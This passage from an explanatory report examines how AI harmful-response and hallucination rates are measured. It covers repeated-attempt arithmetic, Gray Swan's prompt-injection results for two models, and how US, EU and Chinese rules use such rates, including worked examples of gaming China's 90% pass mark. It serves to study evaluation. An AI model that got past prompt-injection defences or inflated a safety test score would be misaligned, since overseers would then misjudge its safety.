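These estimates can't be combined with the later forecasts to find how often the model fails someone in distress, because the two must cover different sets of conversations. OpenAI forecast that 0.02% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies would be unacceptable on mental health, which is twice the share of messages that showed signs of psychosis or mania in 2025. Dividing the first figure by the second would give an impossible failure rate of 200%.

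### Repeated attempts

A failure rate per reply also understates what a persistent person can achieve. If each attempt to get a harmful response has a probability *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

Here (1 − *p*)ᵏ is the chance that every attempt fails.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 15 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
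|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 14% | 63% |
| 5% | 54% | 99% |

Claude Fable 5.1 failed on 0.47% of harmful requests on claude.ai. If every attempt had a 0.47% chance of getting a harmful response, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 38% chance of getting at least one.

Attempts are rarely independent, though. If a model always failed on the same 0.47% of requests and never on the others, repeating a request would make no difference. But a person who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts.

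The GPT-6 Astra card includes a test that accounts for repeated attacks. The security firm Gray Swan measured how well models resist *prompt injection*, in which text from an outside source is meant to divert a model from its user's task. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If the attempts were independent and every scenario equally difficult, these results would imply success rates per attempt of about 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for Sol. If instead every attempt against Astra succeeded in 8.5% of the scenarios and none succeeded in the rest, its rate per attempt would be 8.5%. Astra's true rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%, so a reader can't compare the 15-attempt result with a single-attempt rate from another test.

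Astra's lead could also shrink against a more persistent attacker. If attempts are independent and succeed at the rates above, an attacker who makes 200 of them would succeed at least once about 69% of the time against Astra and 98% against Sol. However, each attempt also gives the developer a chance to notice. OpenAI says it has automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations, which could expose such an attacker even if each message looked harmless by itself.

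## How regulators and standards bodies treat these rates

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decide for themselves which behaviours to measure and which results are good enough for release. Official texts in the United States and the European Union leave most of that choice to developers. China's national standard for generative AI, by contrast, requires at least 90% of a model's sampled replies to test questions to be free of 31 listed risks.

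The main US text is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), or AI 600-1, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The EU covers accuracy in its AI Act and, for information about people, in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). China's State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration issued the standard GB/T 45654-2025, titled *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

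| Text | Does it require a rate? | Pass mark | Role of severity | Who measures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1 | No | None | Part of the definition of risk | The organisation, with independent assessors if it chooses | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, an accuracy level | None | Part of the definition of risk | Usually the provider | Binding once the high-risk duties apply |
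| GDPR | No | None | Can affect the fine | Regulators examine individual complaints | Binding |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Yes | 90% | None in the score | The provider or an outside assessor | Recommended standard that supports compulsory registration |

### NIST's definition and suggested measurements

NIST uses the word *confabulation* for what others call hallucination, partly because some commenters objected that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software. It defines the term as the confident presentation of erroneous or false content. The term also covers output that departs from the prompt or other input, or contradicts something the model wrote earlier in the same context. Because the definition includes false content, a faithful summary of a mistaken article could count as a confabulation, although it would not count as a hallucination on Vectara's leaderboard.

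NIST defines risk by likelihood and severity, as ISO 14971 does. It explains that confabulations become risky when users believe and act on them. In its example, a false summary of a patient's records leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. The document thus covers frequency, severity and detection, but gives no numbers for any of them.

NIST suggests that an organisation look at a model's results on a range of benchmarks before adapting it. The organisation should check the sources and citations in the model's output before release and during use, and avoid drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests. It should also record which risks it can't measure, and why.

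NIST suggests that organisations estimate the error in their metrics and show that each metric measures what it is supposed to. A company that cited its rate on Vectara's leaderboard, which tests summarising, as proof that its chatbot was truthful would therefore need more supporting evidence than one that cited the same rate for a summarising tool.

NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. It recommends involving independent assessors, or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. NIST wrote AI 600-1 under an executive order from President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the document remains available as voluntary guidance.

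NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework that AI 600-1 accompanies, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. Slides from NIST (2026) list a plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. This would not necessarily affect confabulation, which AI 600-1 treats as a separate risk from misinformation campaigns.

### Newer US guidance on testing

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to choosing automated benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The draft recommends that evaluators estimate the uncertainty in their results, qualify their claims, and consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages. Question-level results would have shown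 readers how many test items the 4.2% in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra was based on.

In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers objected that standard accuracy scores treat all failures as equivalent, whether an AI agent returns a result in the wrong format or deletes a company's database. They asked NIST to recommend that evaluators report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity alongside the average.

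They also asked for repeated runs, because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. Suppose each agent completes 70% of its tasks. If the first always fails on the same 30%, its owner can avoid giving it those tasks. If the second has a 70% chance of success on every task, it will complete only about 17% of tasks five times in a row (0.7⁵), and its owner won't know in advance which attempts will fail.

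The Princeton team tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but the team's overall measure of reliability improved only slightly. Those models are now old, and the team calls its findings preliminary. The researchers treat safety as part of reliability, whereas Leveson treats the two as separate, but they agree with her that counting failures is not enough.

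A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers how to estimate the uncertainty in benchmark scores. Suppose a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly. As a prediction of how it would do on similar questions, that score has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points because it rests on only 200 questions, and running the same ones again won't shrink it. NIST recommends a type of statistical model that estimates how hard each question is and separates the sources of variation. NIST tested this approach on results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and found that it often estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Better margins of error would help readers compare close scores on a leaderboard, but they don't show which errors are serious.

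NIST took a different approach in August 2026 with a draft called *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft describes a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own objectives. The comment period closed in October.

The latest draft concerns harmful use more than factual error. On 24 November, NIST asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI, and *uplift* usually means how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it. A harmless-response rate doesn't measure uplift, because a harmful reply may contain only information that a person could easily have found elsewhere.

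The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software according to its intended use and the risk to patients. It has no general limit on hallucinations. In draft guidance from January 2025, it asked makers of AI-enabled devices for performance estimates with confidence intervals and separate results for relevant patient groups. FDA guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that needs the agency's permission to sell a device has a strong reason to follow it.

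### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 15, these systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the instructions for use must declare that level and the metrics the provider used. Article 13 also requires the instructions to mention known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy.

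Neither article names a metric or a minimum. A company selling a tool that summarises job applications could report that 98% of the sentences in its summaries were accurate, or that 82% of the summaries contained no errors. If each summary had ten sentences and errors occurred at random, both statements would describe the same tool (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). A buyer comparing the tool with a rival would have to check that both companies had used the same metric.

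The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but it doesn't require providers to weight their accuracy figures by severity. Article 14 deals with detection separately, requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output.

Most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own compliance, but outside bodies assess some products, including many medical devices. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

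Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers meet them. For the most capable models, developers who sign it agree to run rigorous evaluations, usually with independent evaluators, and to set their own measurable limits on acceptable risk. The code singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Ordinary factual errors are not among them, so a developer can follow the code without publishing a hallucination rate.

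### Complaints about one false statement

A single error can be enough for a complaint under data-protection law. ChatGPT falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. He complained to Norway's data-protection authority and asked it to fine OpenAI, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

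The Austrian privacy group noyb based its complaint on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate. noyb's *AI hallucinations* notes that ChatGPT mixed the invented crime with real details that identified Holmen. He said what scared him most was that someone could read the output and believe it.

OpenAI cannot answer that complaint by citing its average error rate. Suppose a chatbot makes ten claims about each of 100,000 people and 1% of the claims are false. The developer could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy even though the chatbot had made 10,000 false claims. Some would be trivial, such as a wrong graduation year, but one could be an accusation of murder.

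The average error rate might still matter to a regulator, because Article 5(1)(d) also requires "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data. A developer could offer a low and falling rate as evidence that it had taken reasonable steps in general, but this would be weaker evidence that it had done enough for one person who had reported a specific mistake. noyb, the complainant, considers the breach beyond doubt, but its view is not a ruling.

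In an earlier case, in April 2024, noyb complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the data but could block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Blocking would lower the hallucination rate on most tests by replacing a false answer with a refusal, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted the false information erased.

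ChatGPT stopped repeating the story about Holmen after an update. noyb attributes the change to the chatbot's new ability to search the internet for people. But Holmen and noyb worry that the false information may remain inside the model, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. When noyb filed the complaint, it was unclear whether Norway's regulator should investigate, because OpenAI has an office in Ireland. noyb directed the complaint at the US company, arguing that the Irish office was not solely responsible.

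People can make complaints of this kind only if they find the error. Holmen saw what ChatGPT had written about him, but someone whose landlord or employer asked ChatGPT about them might never learn what it answered. The number of complaints, like the number of fake citations that judges have caught, is therefore a poor measure of the error rate.

### China's question banks and pass marks

China's national standard took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers public generative AI services, especially those that could shape public opinion, and supports their registration with the authorities. The "T" in GB/T means it is recommended, not mandatory. Its predecessor was a technical document from the same standards committee, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003. It instructed providers to assess their services against its requirements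 and submit the results when registering.

Both texts list the same 31 types of risk in five groups. Eight are violations of what the authorities call socialist core values, including inciting subversion of the state and promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including endangering their health. The last two, grossly inaccurate content and unhelpful content, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

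A provider builds three banks of test questions and updates them at least once a month.

| Test | Minimum bank | Minimum random sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of replies |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

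People must check one sample of 1,000 replies and software must check another, and the model must score at least 90% on both. The third test stops a provider from passing by having its model refuse every sensitive question. Its questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history and culture, as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

The 90% applies to the model's direct output, before any other processing. As with Anthropic's tests without a system prompt, the finished product may therefore be safer than the score suggests. The question bank is also a challenge set, so its failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

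Under the standard, factual errors count only if they are harmful enough to fall under another heading, or if they are grossly wrong in one of the more sensitive kinds of service. A plausible error about a minor historical date would probably not count. Under a separate clause, providers are to use technical measures to reduce erroneous content, but the standard sets no maximum hallucination rate.

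The refusal test has a different weakness, because it counts refusals rather than harmless replies. OpenAI trains its models to give a safe partial answer to some questions instead of refusing. Such an answer could contain none of the 31 risks and still lower the refusal rate.

#### Passing while failing one category

The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130, so the provider can divide the remaining 870 questions in a bank of 2,000 as it likes. The 90% pass mark applies to the whole sample, not to each risk separately.

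The table shows what would happen if a model failed every question about certain risks and gave an acceptable reply to everything else. It assumes a bank of 2,000 questions, with the minimum number on the failed risks.

| What the model always fails on | Questions in the bank | Expected in a sample of 1,000 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endangering someone's health | 20 | 10 | 99% |
| Promoting terrorism or extremism | 50 | 25 | 97.5% |
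| Any three risks with 50 questions each | 150 | 75 | 92.5% |
| Any four risks with 50 questions each | 200 | 100 | 90% |

A model could give dangerous health advice in response to every test prompt requesting it and still score about 99%. A model that failed completely on three of the 17 most heavily tested risks would almost certainly pass, and one that failed completely on four would be borderline.

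With a larger bank, the provider might not notice the problem. If 20 of a bank's 10,000 questions concerned health, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of those 20 about 12% of the time.

The refusal test wouldn't reliably catch such a failure either. It only has to cover the first 17 risks, with at least 20 questions on each, so it may include no questions about endangering health. If a model answered all 20 questions about terrorism in a bank of 500 and refused the other 480, it would refuse 96% of the bank and pass on a random sample of 300 about 95% of the time.

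Other clauses should make this outcome less likely. Models must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and providers must promptly deal with safety problems they find while running the service. A provider that knew its model always helped with terrorism would be breaking those rules, whatever the model's score. But neither rule sets a numerical threshold, so an inspector would need to look beyond the pass rate to enforce them.

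The test checks the overall rate fairly well. A model that would fail on 11% of a 2,000-question bank would pass the test on one random sample of 1,000 about 9% of the time. It would pass on two independent samples less than 1% of the time, provided that both the people and the software graded correctly.

A separate pass mark for each risk need not require a much larger test. If a model gives 29 acceptable replies to 29 questions about one risk, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar questions is below about 10%. Testing all 31 risks this way would take 899 questions, fewer than the standard already samples. But many reasonably good models would fail. A model with a true failure rate of 5% on one risk would make at least one mistake in 29 questions about 77% of the time.

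#### Who runs the test

Under TC260-003, a provider could assess itself or hire an outside agency. If it assessed itself, it needed signatures from the people responsible for the company, the safety assessment and the legal review. Regulators and outside assessors can also use the new standard as a reference. The provider still writes the questions, which gives it considerable influence over the score.

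The 2025 text is looser in some respects. TC260-003 put the refusal rates of 95% and 5% in its main requirements. The new standard moves them to an appendix of reference methods but keeps the 90% pass mark in the main text. TC260-003 also called for measures such as suspension when a user entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day. The new standard lets providers choose the number of times.

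Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated both documents, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely. Several of those companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, helped draft the 2025 standard. They know better than most regulators what is technically feasible, but they also benefit from a test their models can pass.

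### International standards

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define reliability in their trustworthiness vocabulary, ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, as an item's ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. By that definition, a hallucination rate is evidence of reliability only if the tester also states what the model had to do and under what conditions. The definition doesn't cover how much harm a failure would cause.

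NIST hopes to contribute to a more specific standard on testing AI, and released an outline for one in 2025. The standard would help practitioners design suitable tests for particular systems, and was meant to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards. Like AI 200-2, the outline covers how to choose tests, not what score a model should get.

An international network of government AI institutes has agreed on good practice for automated tests. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) does not cover how to interpret results, or refusal testing, which it classes with adversarial testing. An evaluator could follow it to run a benchmark consistently but would need other guidance to decide whether a harmless-response rate of 95% was good enough.

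### Arguments over numerical thresholds

The Princeton University researchers favour thresholds. They point out that aircraft systems must meet specific reliability targets before entering service, and that the targets depend on how serious a failure would be. They suggest that similar targets could inform decisions about deploying AI. They would also require higher reliability from systems that act alone. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work, but not to replace that person.

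A threshold also gives auditors something definite to check. An outsider who has the questions, replies and grades can recalculate a Chinese provider's score and see whether it reached 90%. Without a threshold, a company can call almost any result acceptable.

Thresholds may not make services comparable. Each Chinese provider writes its own question bank, so a model that scores 96% on one bank may be less safe than a model that scores 92% on another. Comparing them fairly would require asking them the same questions and grading the answers in the same way.

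Larry Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, argues against relying on pass marks. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026), he welcomes NIST's decision not to give organisations a standard list of tests in AI 200-2. He accepts that auditors want evidence and regulators want proof of controls. But in his experience with technology risk, organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk.

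Marks highlights NIST's warning about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The Chinese test would be easy to game. If a model fails 220 questions in a bank of 2,000, its score is 89%. If the provider adds 250 questions that the model handles safely, the score rises to 90.2%, although none of the original replies has changed. The standard requires the bank to be representative, so an auditor could object that the larger bank no longer was, but would have to prove it.

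Keeping test questions secret makes a test harder to game. NIST has launched an evaluation programme that uses test data developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It will start with models that process images as well as text. But outsiders can't check hidden questions for mistakes, which is also a problem with Vectara's private articles.

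Marks is also concerned that managers may see that a system has passed and assume that somebody has dealt with the risk. He would ask what the test was meant to find out, why the testers chose those measurements, what limited the results and what the testers left out. For a Chinese service that scored 99%, asking the last two could reveal that only ten of the 1,000 sampled questions concerned people's health.

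These objections apply more to a single overall pass mark than to the aircraft model, where the limit depends on the consequences of a failure. A regulator could allow a 10% failure rate for mildly unfair remarks about an occupation and 0.1% for advice that endangers someone's health. But by the rule of three, a tester would need about 3,000 health replies without a failure to support the stricter limit, 150 times the 20 questions that the Chinese standard requires.

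Disclosure is easier to require than a limit on error rates. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems require providers to declare their accuracy metrics, and the Texas settlement requires Pieces Technologies to explain the metrics it advertises or have an independent auditor support them. A hospital can then apply a stricter limit than a marketing agency would. Disclosure helps less when the people at risk aren't the buyers. Holmen could not have protected himself by reading ChatGPT's error rates, because anyone could ask the chatbot about him.
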